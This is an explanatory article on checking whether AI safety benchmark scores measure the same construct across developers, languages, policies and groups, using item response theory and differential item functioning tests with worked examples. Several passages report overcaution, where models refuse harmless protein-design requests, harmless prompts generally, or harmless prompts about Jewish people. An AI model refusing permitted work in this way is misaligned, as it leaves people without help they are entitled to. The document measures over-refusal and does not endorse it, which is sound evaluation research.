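# Checking that safety benchmarks measure the same construct across policies, languages and groups

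## What does it mean for a safety score to be comparable?

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how a language model responds to requests related to harm. Testers send the model a fixed list of prompts, judge whether each response is acceptable, and report the share that are. People then compare one company's model with another's, this year's version with last year's, or answers in English with answers in Swahili. These comparisons assume that the test measured the same thing in each case.

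Designers of school exams and psychological questionnaires encountered this assumption long before language models existed, and their field, psychometrics, has tools for examining it. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each response from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Measurement invariance means that equally able test-takers have the same chance of giving each response, whatever their group. Researchers have recently begun to apply both to safety benchmarks.

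### Two models with the same score

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on requests about protein design. As a control, they wrote 15 requests that any well-behaved model ought to refuse and sent each one five times. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Grok 4.20, from the American company xAI, each refused all 75 times, for a refusal score of 100% on this control.

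The main test had 141 other prompts in sets of three. The prompts in each set gave the same design task and differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Kimi refused about 95% of these prompts, so even if it refused everything in the two riskier thirds, it also refused well over 80% of the harmless third. Grok's refusals followed the risk much more closely. Its refusal rate was 79 percentage points higher for the riskiest third than for the harmless third, the widest gap of any model, so it refused at most 21% of the harmless prompts.

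Kimi's perfect score on the control is therefore weak evidence that it recognises dangerous requests, because it turns away most protein-design requests of any kind. Grok's identical score is better evidence. (Whether a model ought to refuse the riskiest third is open to argument, since those prompts kept a legitimate research setting.)

### What goes into a score

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for such a test. A prompt P goes to a system L with settings φ, such as the hidden instructions that precede the conversation and the amount of randomness in the output. The system returns a response R = L(P; φ). A judge J, which may be a person, a language model or a simple program that searches for phrases like "I cannot", labels the response 1 or 0. The score is the average of these labels over all the prompts. The paper is about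 attacks, so a 1 means that an attack succeeded, whereas in a safety score a 1 means that the response was safe.

The criterion s is the correct ruling on whether the response is undesirable. Where a company's rules define what is undesirable, s is the ruling an expert would give under those rules. The people running the benchmark can't observe s for every response, so they use the judge's ruling, J, instead, but any conclusion about safety is still a conclusion about s.

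A safety score depends on how the tester combines responses. Suppose a model gives an unsafe response to a certain prompt one time in ten. If the tester draws one response, the expected failure rate is 10%. If the tester draws ten and counts the prompt as failed when any of them is unsafe, the expected rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A larger sample would not make the two rates comparable, because they estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatches of this kind to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

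Benchmarks also differ in which behaviour earns the point. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and scored each one with the judge that its makers prescribe. Six of the eight show the range:

| Benchmark | The model scores 1 when it… | Judge | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | refuses a harmful request | phrase matching | 520 |
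| HarmBench | refuses a harmful request | language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | refuses a harmful request | specially trained language model | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | refuses a harmful request | classifier | 802 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answers a harmless request that looks harmful | language model | 1,318 |
| TruthfulQA | gives a truthful answer | BLEURT-20, a text-comparison program | 817 |

Here, an item is one prompt together with the rule for scoring the response. A refusal earns the point on the first four benchmarks but loses it on OR-Bench-Hard, where the requests are harmless and refusing them is over-refusal. TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers. Truthfulness is separate from refusal, because a model can decline every request for a weapon and still repeat common misconceptions.

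Models with similarly low rates of unsafe responses can differ widely in over-refusal, which is how often they refuse harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates on OR-Bench for 21 open-weight models. Llama-3-8B responded unsafely to 0.30% of the harmful prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.16%, a difference too small to matter for most purposes, but Llama refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and Qwen only 0.80%. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and responding unsafely to 11.70% of harmful ones. Across the 21 models the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03), but several models almost never complied with harmful prompts, and with so little variation among them a correlation would be hard to detect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, using other benchmarks and more models, found a marked trade-off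 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

A response can be harmless without being a refusal. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna, when asked directly for harmful things, gave harmful answers 2.7% of the time and explicitly refused 46.0% of the time. DrugAgent, a research agent running on the same model, gave harmful answers 1.3% of the time and refused 8.7% of the time. The agent therefore looks far less safe than the bare model when judged by refusals, but slightly safer when judged by harmful answers. Because different evaluators produced the two rates, we can't use them to determine what the remaining responses contained. Those responses may have been vague, evasive, off topic, or helpful without being harmful.

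### Constructs and validity

In psychometrics, a construct is the attribute that a score is meant to measure, such as truthfulness or the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Testers cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the responses they collect. Construct validity concerns whether that inference is sound.

Construct validity has more than one definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about its target. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter account from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid if and only if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the results. The stricter account has a practical advantage for safety work because testers who use it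 must ask whether "safety" is a single attribute that a score could measure.

A construct is also different from the number that a statistical model produces. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, distinguish a latent variable, which is a mathematical quantity that an analyst estimates from responses, from a construct, which gets its meaning from a theory. An analyst can estimate a latent variable even if the test measures no meaningful construct. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and a judge could apply it without error, but the scores would have no bearing on safety.

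### Meredith's definition of invariance

The standard definition of measurement invariance comes from the psychologist William Meredith. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, credits it to a 1989 paper by Gideon Mellenbergh and writes it as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v.

X stands for the observed responses, W for the attribute that the test is supposed to measure, and V for whatever sorts the test-takers into groups. F is a probability distribution, and the bar means "given". The equation states that once the attribute is known, knowing the group as well adds nothing to a prediction of the responses. For a single item with two outcomes it becomes

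P(pass | θ, group) = P(pass | θ),

where θ is the test-taker's ability. The equation does not depend on any particular statistical model; *Scale length does matter* uses the same form, with different letters, to cover both IRT and factor analysis, the older technique that Meredith worked with.

The definition allows groups to differ on the attribute. Meredith assumes that the attribute and the group are related, since otherwise the problem would be trivial. A finding of invariance applies only to the grouping that someone has examined. Meredith points out that a test may be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is divided by age. Similarly, a benchmark might work the same way for two developers' models but differently for older and newer models within each company.

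Meredith suspected that item bias usually comes from an additional attribute that the test's makers did not intend to measure. For example, a model's score on a safety item in awkwardly translated Bengali may depend partly on how well it handles bad Bengali.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) applies Meredith's definition to language models. It describes invariance as necessary for valid comparison between populations. If invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. Invariance is not sufficient, though, because the hibiscus test might well be invariant across every developer without measuring anything worth knowing.

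### Item response theory

To check whether equally able test-takers respond alike, an analyst first needs an estimate of ability. A raw pass rate is a poor one, because it depends on which items the test happened to include. IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the items together, from the full table of who passed what. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat language models as the test-takers and safe responses as the correct answers, and use the two-parameter model:

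P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difficulty b is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, a model of ability 0 has a(θ − b) = 1.5 × (0 − 1) = −1.5, so its probability of behaving safely is σ(−1.5) = 0.18. At ability 1 the expression is zero and the probability is 0.50. At ability 2 the expression is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume in their fits that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, so 0 is roughly an average model in the pool and 1 is one standard deviation better. An average model would therefore behave safely on this item less than one time in five.

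The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination, so that items differ only in difficulty. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for test-takers who pass without the ability in question:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

In a multiple-choice examination c represents lucky guesses. In a safety test it could represent a weak model that fails to understand a harmful request and returns something useless, which the judge marks as safe. With a floor, b is no longer the point of even chances; it is the ability at which the probability lies halfway between c and 1. For an item with b = 1 the three versions give:

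| Version | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter, a = 1 for all items | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Two-parameter, a = 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Three-parameter, a = 1.5, c = 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Which version suits safety data depends partly on the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight. Adding a floor improved the fit on only one of them, by the more lenient of two criteria. Stewart and colleagues ranked the versions differently, using responses from 81 AI models on HarmBench. When they assumed a single ability, the one-parameter model predicted held-out responses better than the two-parameter model, and the three-parameter model did slightly better still. However, they had fewer AI models and a different scoring rule, and they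 found more broadly that a single ability was not enough to describe those data.

A safety item is difficult when safe behaviour, as the judge scores it, is rare, whereas a difficult arithmetic problem takes skill to solve. The prompt might disguise a harmful request cleverly, it might be a plain request that most developers see no reason to refuse, or the judge might be too strict. On an over-refusal benchmark, a difficult item is a harmless request that most models refuse. High "ability" on a safety benchmark doesn't require understanding the prompts either. A program that replied "I cannot help with that" to everything would have very high ability on AdvBench and very low ability on OR-Bench-Hard.

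There are reasons to doubt that item response theory (IRT) carries over from examinations to safety benchmarks. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) argues for psychometric methods in AI evaluation generally but leaves safety out of its scope, because the "correct" response to a safety prompt depends on context and values. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) does apply IRT to safety benchmarks, but notes that they differ from capability tests in that many models score near the ceiling and the items cover varied kinds of harm with no single underlying competence. The arithmetic still works, because IRT needs only a scoring rule, but θ, the trait it estimates, then means safety as that rule defines it. This limits what anyone can conclude from θ, and makes comparisons between scores produced under different rules among those that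 most need checking.

Truong and colleagues also warn that IRT does not guarantee invariance. In theory, an item's difficulty stays the same whichever test-takers the analyst samples, but only if the IRT model is correct. If a benchmark measures several abilities and the analyst fits a model with only one, the estimates become biased.

### A real difference or a biased item

Groups can differ on an item for two separate reasons, and the same example item (a = 1.5, b = 1) shows both. Suppose two developers have ten models each. Developer A has eight models of ability 2 and two of ability 0, and Developer B has the reverse. The item works the same way for all the models. A's expected pass rate is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18, or 69%, and B's is 31%. The 38-point gap is real because A has more safe models. It disappears among models of ability 2.

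Now suppose that each developer has five models of ability 2 and five of ability 0, but that the item has difficulty 2 for B's models, perhaps because its wording matches examples that A used in training. A's pass rate is 50%. B's models of ability 2 pass half the time and those of ability 0 about 5% of the time, so B's rate is 27%. The gap remains when the analyst compares models of equal ability, and it is not evidence about which developer's models are safer overall. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, or DIF. Every method for detecting it needs some way to match test-takers on ability before comparing them.

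Stewart and colleagues found something close to the first case in real data. On the HarmBench items of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, models available only through their developers' services averaged 0.776, while models with downloadable weights averaged 0.507. After matching models on ability, they found no detectable difference between the two kinds on any of the 398 items. With only 81 models, the check could have missed small biases, but it gave no evidence that faulty items produced the gap.

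A large raw difference between groups is therefore not, by itself, evidence of DIF. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, after adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk. They did not match the models on ability, and did not need to, since they wanted to know which models refuse more. Their estimate cannot show whether Anthropic's models and equally cautious models from other developers differ in how likely they are to refuse particular prompts.

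### The groups that a safety benchmark meets

In human testing, the groups are usually kinds of people, but Meredith's V can be anything that divides the observations into groups. Safety benchmarks involve several types of group, some based on features of the test rather than of the test-taker.

| Groups | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | the model and any filter around it | prompts, policy, judge |
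| Languages | the language of the prompt | the model, the intended request, policy, judge |
| Policies | the written rules on what counts as a violation | prompts, responses, the judge applying the rules |
| Judges | the program or person applying the rules | prompts, responses, policy |
| Raters | the background of the people who judge | prompts, responses, instructions |
| People named in prompts | the group that the prompt mentions | the model, the rest of the wording, policy, judge |

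Developers are the nearest equivalent to groups of human examinees, but it is not always clear whether a benchmark is testing a developer's model or the service around it. On the control requests in *RefusalBench*, every refusal from Anthropic's models came from a content filter that blocked the request. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between providers to the service through which they reached the models, and not necessarily to the models themselves. Someone who runs the same model through another service may be testing a different system.

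When the groups are languages, the same model appears in every group. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 combinations of model and settings on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, from English to Javanese. If a model scores worse in Javanese, it may really be less safe in that language, or a particular prompt may have become harder or easier in translation. Zhang and colleagues give each explanation its own term in their equation. They separate the two using anchor items, which are prompts that they assume work the same way in every language and that put all the languages on one scale.

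When a benchmark's policy or judge changes, the responses stay the same and only their scores change. Weidener and colleagues classified 15.8% of all responses in their main test as partial compliance, in which the model did some of the task but left out substantial parts and added caveats. The same responses give an overall refusal rate of 30.2% if only outright and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% if partial and empty responses count as well. However, if a benchmark gives the policy to the model as an instruction, changing the policy may change the responses too.

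Demographic groups can affect safety scores in two ways. People of different backgrounds may rate the same response differently, and a model may treat the same request differently depending on which group it mentions. The second effect is hard to isolate because prompts about different groups also differ in other ways. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Overall refusal rates are also affected by the mix of prompts, because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of such a collection and models refuse toxic prompts more often whichever group they mention. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each group's overall rate as if every group had the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts, which changed some rates by as much as 2.16 percentage points. This correction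 is not the same as matching test-takers on ability, so any remaining gap could still come from differences in wording.

### How seldom anyone checks

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested; the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting fairly modest evidence such as an argument that the tasks resemble real work. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

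Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, 81% covered only risks known in advance, and only 38% tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. They describe how benchmarks substitute a set of prompts for an abstract idea of safety, and then a number for the responses. They also note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

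Both sets of percentages come from readers' judgements and are approximate. Bean and colleagues had two people code a sample of 46 articles, and agreement was only moderate. Yu and colleagues say their counts should be treated as indicating trends. The figures also concern validity in general, which is much easier to support than invariance. A benchmark's makers can support validity with a good argument about content, while a test of invariance needs every model's response to every item, and enough models in each group to compare.

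## How is it tested whether an item works the same way for two groups?

Every test of invariance starts from a table with one row per model and one column per item, where each cell is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The simpler methods match models from the two groups on ability and compare their pass rates on one item at a time. Others fit a statistical model to each group and compare the estimates. All these methods need some items that work the same way in both groups, and finding those items is harder than running the tests.

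### Mantel-Haenszel

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the best-known method in 1959 for studies of disease, where researchers needed to compare sick and healthy people who were alike in other respects. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed its use on test items.

The analyst sorts the test-takers into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and counts each group's passes and failures within each band. Suppose that developers A and B each have ten models in each of three bands, with these results on one item:

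| Ability band | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.50 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3.86 |

The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of failures. In the low band they are 4/6 for A and 2/8 for B, so the odds ratio is (4 × 8) / (6 × 2) = 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean that matched models from the two developers had equal odds. To combine the bands, the analyst adds up the top products and the bottom products separately, dividing each product by the number of models in its band. Every band here has 20 models, so the divisor cancels:

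common odds ratio = (32 + 42 + 27) / (12 + 12 + 7) = 101/31 = 3.26.

Among models of similar ability, A's odds of passing are about three times B's. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) pairs this procedure with standardization, which describes the difference in more familiar units by averaging the gaps in pass rate within the bands. The gaps here are 20, 30 and 20 percentage points, for an average of about 23.

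The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. In the example, the result is −2.35 × ln 3.26 = −2.78. Zero means no differential item functioning (DIF), and a negative value means the item is harder for the focal group, the group whose treatment the analyst is checking (here B).

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American pupils, sorts items into three categories on this scale. According to NAEP's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria*, an item falls in category A, "no DIF", if its absolute value is below 1 or does not differ significantly from 0. It falls in category C, which is a strong indication of DIF, if its absolute value is above 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items fall in category B. The example's value of −2.78 is well past the size that category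 C requires.

Size is only half of the rule, however. If the developer made no difference, A would expect half of the passes in each band: 3, 5.5 and 8, or 16.5 in all. A actually has 20, an excess of 3.5. The variance of A's passes in a band is n_A n_B m₁ m₀ / (N²(N − 1)), where n_A and n_B are the group sizes, m₁ and m₀ the total passes and failures, and N the number of models. The three bands add up to 3.25. After subtracting 0.5 from the excess, a correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers, the analyst gets

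χ² = (3.5 − 0.5)² / 3.25 = 2.77,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10. A gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the item worked the same way for both developers. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.99 to 10.7, so the data fit anything from no difference to a tenfold one. Under NAEP's rule the item goes into category A, despite its size.

Sixty models are therefore too few to establish even this gap. With twice as many models and the same pass rates, the p-value would be about 0.01. Educational testers usually have far more people. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* illustrates the method with a mathematics test taken by 755 girls and women and 745 boys and men. The note *DIF detection* reports that in a 1989 comparison by Schulz and colleagues, Mantel-Haenszel detected differences between the sexes with groups of 1,000 but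 not with groups of 100. Even with large samples, the rule for category C often misses DIF, as Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*. Stewart and colleagues applied Mantel-Haenszel to HarmBench with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, divided among three bands.

If the bands are wide, A's models may be more able than B's within the same band, and the difference in ability will look like DIF. Narrower bands reduce this problem but soon contain too few models. Zhang and colleagues compared English with nine other languages and could not compute the statistic for about 32% of their prompt-language combinations, because too many bands were empty or nearly empty.

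Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, describes Holland and Thayer's result that, under the Rasch model, an item with the same response curve in both groups will satisfy the Mantel-Haenszel null hypothesis when the analyst matches on test score. That result does not cover items with unequal discrimination, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the Rasch model on all eight of their safety benchmarks. On such data, matching on test score could cause the Mantel-Haenszel test to flag a fair item.

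### Logistic regression

Mantel-Haenszel produces one odds ratio for all the bands, so it works best when the advantage is similar at every level of ability. Suppose A passes 2, 5 and 8 times out of 10 in the three bands, and B passes 4, 5 and 6 times. B does better among weak models and A does better among strong ones. Multiplying A's passes by B's failures in each band gives a total of 12 + 25 + 32 = 69, and multiplying A's failures by B's passes gives 32 + 25 + 12 = 69. The common odds ratio is therefore 1, and the method does not detect the differences in the weak and strong bands.

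Psychometricians call this non-uniform DIF: the gap between equally able members of the two groups changes with ability and may reverse. In uniform DIF one group has the same advantage, measured in log-odds, at every ability. As *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) points out, Mantel-Haenszel is not designed to detect the non-uniform kind. Hariharan Swaminathan and H. Jane Rogers had proposed a more general method in 1990, which uses the equation

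ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG.

P is the probability of passing, θ is the matching variable (total score or estimated ability), and G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The coefficient β₂ measures uniform DIF and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF.

For the item in the earlier example, with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 1, β₁ is 1.5 and β₀ is −1.5. If the item has difficulty 2 for B's models, β₂ is −1.5 and β₃ is 0. If its discrimination also falls to 0.75 for B's models, β₃ becomes −0.75, and the disadvantage to B grows with ability.

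The analyst fits the equation first with ability alone, then with ability and group, and finally with all the terms. If the added terms have no real effect, twice the gain in log-likelihood between two fits roughly follows a chi-square distribution. To be significant at the 5% level, this doubled gain must exceed 3.84 for one added coefficient, or 5.99 for both together.

Logistic regression does not need bands, but it assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the matching variable. It also fails when every model in a group passes the item, which is common on easy safety items, because the estimate of β₂ becomes infinite. Stewart and colleagues checked their Mantel-Haenszel results using a version with a ridge penalty, which keeps coefficients finite by pulling them towards zero.

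### Lord's chi-square

Frederic Lord's method, which he described in a 1980 book on item response theory, compares the item's parameters directly. The analyst estimates discrimination and difficulty separately in each group, puts the two sets of estimates on a common scale, and computes

χ² = (v_A − v_B)ᵀ (Σ_A + Σ_B)⁻¹ (v_A − v_B).

Here v_A holds the item's two estimates (a, b) in group A, and Σ_A holds their variances and covariance; v_B and Σ_B are defined the same way for group B. With two parameters, the 5% threshold is again 5.99.

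When only the difficulty is tested, the formula reduces to the squared difference divided by the sum of the squared standard errors. For example, if an item has difficulty 0.8 for A (standard error 0.3) and 1.6 for B (standard error 0.4), then χ² = 0.8² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 2.56, which is below the one-parameter threshold of 3.84. Halving both standard errors, which takes about four times as many models, raises χ² to 10.24.

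Lord's method can detect both kinds of DIF, but it needs enough models in each group to estimate the item's parameters separately for each. Stewart and colleagues decided against group-specific IRT estimates for this reason. Zhang and colleagues had 61 combinations of model and settings tested in every language, and they used Lord's chi-square. In their simulations, they flagged an item only if the test was statistically significant and the item's difficulty differed between groups by more than 0.5, to exclude differences that were significant but trivial.

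### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers who work with questionnaires usually test all the items together, using factor analysis. Sühr and colleagues give the basic equation for the answer to item i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

The attribute is ξ. The intercept α_i is the average answer of someone for whom ξ is 0, the loading λ_i is the amount by which the answer rises when ξ rises by one unit, and ε_i is noise. In multi-group factor analysis the analyst fits this equation to all the groups at once, then forces more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups and watches how much worse the fit becomes. Each step keeps the constraints of the steps above it:

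| Step | What the analyst holds equal | What it permits one to compare | Equivalent in IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items measure which attribute | the general structure, but no numbers | the same items measure the same abilities |
| Metric | loadings | relationships between the attribute and other variables | equal discrimination, a |
| Scalar | intercepts | group averages on the attribute | equal a and equal difficulty, b |
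| Strict | variance of the noise | the spread of raw scores as well | none in the two-parameter model |

Comparing averages, for example to rank two developers by safety, requires scalar invariance because a group's average answer is α_i + λ_i × (its average on ξ). Suppose two groups have the same average on ξ and the same loading of 0.8, but one group's intercept is 0.4 higher. Its average answer will also be 0.4 higher, and an analyst who assumes equal intercepts will conclude that the group is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 units higher on the attribute. The higher intercept does not change how steeply answers rise with ξ within each group, so metric invariance is enough for comparing relationships, such as whether safety rises with model size equally fast within each developer.

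Multiplying out the two-parameter IRT formula gives a(θ − b) = −ab + aθ, so the discrimination a corresponds to the loading and −ab to the intercept. An item that passes the metric step but fails the scalar step therefore has uniform DIF, and one that fails the metric step has non-uniform DIF.

Adding constraints always makes the fit somewhat worse, and in a large sample a chi-square test will reject almost any constraint. Analysts therefore rely on changes in fit indices. A perfect fit has a comparative fit index (CFI) of 1 and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of 0. In 2002 Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed that a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 should count against invariance. In 2007 Fang Fang Chen proposed adding a second criterion, a rise in RMSEA of 0.015 or more. She also used the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR), with limits of 0.030 at the metric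 step and 0.010 at the scalar step. These limits are conventions based on simulations with two groups, so a result close to a limit is weak evidence for or against invariance.

### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

A recent survey shows what the steps look like in practice. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions to 12 questions about how trustworthy scientists are. The questions cover four aspects of trustworthiness, including competence, benevolence and openness. With all the countries in one analysis, weighted to match their populations, the fit was:

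| Step | CFI | Change | RMSEA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.956 | | 0.077 | |
| Metric | 0.950 | −0.006 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| Scalar | 0.921 | −0.029 | 0.090 | +0.013 |
| Strict | 0.870 | −0.051 | 0.106 | +0.016 |

Yang and Ma accepted metric invariance and rejected scalar invariance. At the scalar step, CFI fell by almost three times the usual limit, although the rise in RMSEA was just within its limit. Poor fit in a few countries does not explain the failure, because CFI still fell by 0.020 at that step when Yang and Ma kept only the 24 countries where the four-part structure fitted well by a strict standard. By the usual interpretation, researchers can compare how trust relates to other attitudes in different countries, but they cannot rank the countries by average trust.

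To see how much the failure affects the ranking, Yang and Ma recalculated it with alignment, a method that estimates group averages while allowing some loadings and intercepts to differ. They obtained usable results for only two of the four aspects, benevolence and openness. The new ranking correlated at 0.971 with the original, but 62 of the 68 countries changed position, by a median of three places.

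Most of this movement came from dropping half of the questions. When Yang and Ma dropped the same questions without aligning anything, 62 countries also changed position, again by a median of three places. Aligning the six remaining questions then moved 36 countries, by a median of one place and at most 11. Similarly, the survey's link between populist attitudes and lower trust in scientists disappeared with the aligned scores, but its estimated strength did not differ significantly between the aligned and unaligned versions of the six questions.

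Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the steps. Yang and Ma cite Welzel and colleagues, who argue that comparisons can still be valid under some kinds of imperfect equivalence. They also cite a reply by Meuleman and colleagues, who argue that the effects of imperfect equivalence are hard to tell apart from real differences between groups. The trust survey gives some support to both views, because the broad order of countries held up but many exact positions did not.

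### Why some items must be assumed invariant

All of these methods share a limitation that more data cannot remove. In the IRT formula, the chance of passing depends only on θ − b, the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If an analyst adds the same number to the ability of every model in group B and to the difficulty of every item for group B, the predicted probabilities do not change.

On the earlier item with discrimination 1.5, a model of ability −1 facing difficulty 1 passes with probability σ(1.5 × (−1 − 1)) = σ(−3), or about 5%. A model of ability 0 facing difficulty 2 has the same probability of passing. If every item shows this pattern, the responses are equally consistent with B's models being one unit less safe and with the whole test being one unit harder for them.

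Matching on total score has the same problem. If every item is one unit harder for B, a B model of ability 1 will tend to get the same total as an A model of ability 0. The analyst puts them in the same band, finds that they pass each item equally often, and reports no DIF. If only half of the items are one unit harder for B, matching makes those items look about half a unit too hard for B and the fair items about half a unit too easy.

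The analyst must therefore bring in an assumption from outside the responses, usually that certain items, called anchors, work the same way in both groups. The analyst then treats any difference on the anchors as a difference in ability and judges the other items against the anchors. The analyst could instead assume that the groups have the same average ability, though that would be odd in a study comparing how safe developers are, or that the biases cancel out over the whole test. Zhang and colleagues combined anchors with a statistical prior under which most prompts have little or no shift of their own and a few have large ones.

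### Choosing the anchors

In educational testing, the standard way to find anchors is purification. The analyst matches test-takers on their total score across all the items and tests each item for DIF, then removes the flagged items from the matching score and tests every item again, repeating until the set of flagged items stops changing. Zwick's review found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF favours the same group, but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced between the groups. Zwick advises purifying if the pattern is unknown.

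The procedure is circular because testing for DIF requires unbiased items, which can only be found by testing for DIF. If the first round makes large errors, later rounds may build on them.

Zhang and colleagues first left out prompts that almost always or almost never got a safe response, because these carry little information. Purification then left no anchors, because hardly any prompt behaved the same way in all ten languages. When the researchers put the extreme prompts back, some anchors survived, but these covered such a narrow range of difficulty that the researchers could barely separate the difficulty of a language from the shifts of individual prompts (the two correlated at 0.943).

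They settled for a less demanding rule. They computed Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, averaged it for each prompt, and chose as anchors the 40 prompts out of 315 with the lowest averages. They gave the anchors' shifts a strong prior that kept them close to zero, rather than fixing them at zero. The anchors did better than the other candidates, with a median chi-square of 20.0 compared with 51.8, but a check with logistic regression still flagged each anchor for non-uniform DIF in three of the nine languages on average. Because this check matched on total score, it could not have caught a bias that affected all the prompts alike.

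Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to show when the rule fails. They generated responses with known biased prompts, applied the rule, and counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors were biased. In the balanced condition, half of the biased prompts were too hard in the other languages and half were too easy. In the one-sided condition, all of them were too hard. The realistic condition used the mixture they had estimated from their real data.

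| Prompts that are biased | Biased anchors, balanced | Biased anchors, realistic | Biased anchors, one-sided | One-sided, choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 24.3% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% | 50.2% |

When half of the prompts are biased in the same direction, the rule does worse than picking anchors blindly, because the biased prompts resemble one another and the fair ones begin to look like the exceptions. The results for the realistic condition are more encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of what is realistic depends on the anchors they chose.

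Using knowledge from outside the responses can avoid this circularity. For example, bilingual reviewers could choose prompts whose translations they consider exact, before anyone looks at the results. Their choice might still be wrong, but it would not depend on the scores that those prompts are meant to put on a common scale.

### Testing hundreds of items

A safety benchmark often has several hundred items, and an analyst who tests each one at the 5% level will flag about 5% of the fair items by chance. For the 398 usable items in HarmBench, that means about 20 false alarms if no item has DIF. The actual false-alarm rate can be higher or lower than 5%, depending on test length, group sizes and other factors, as Kim notes in *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning*.

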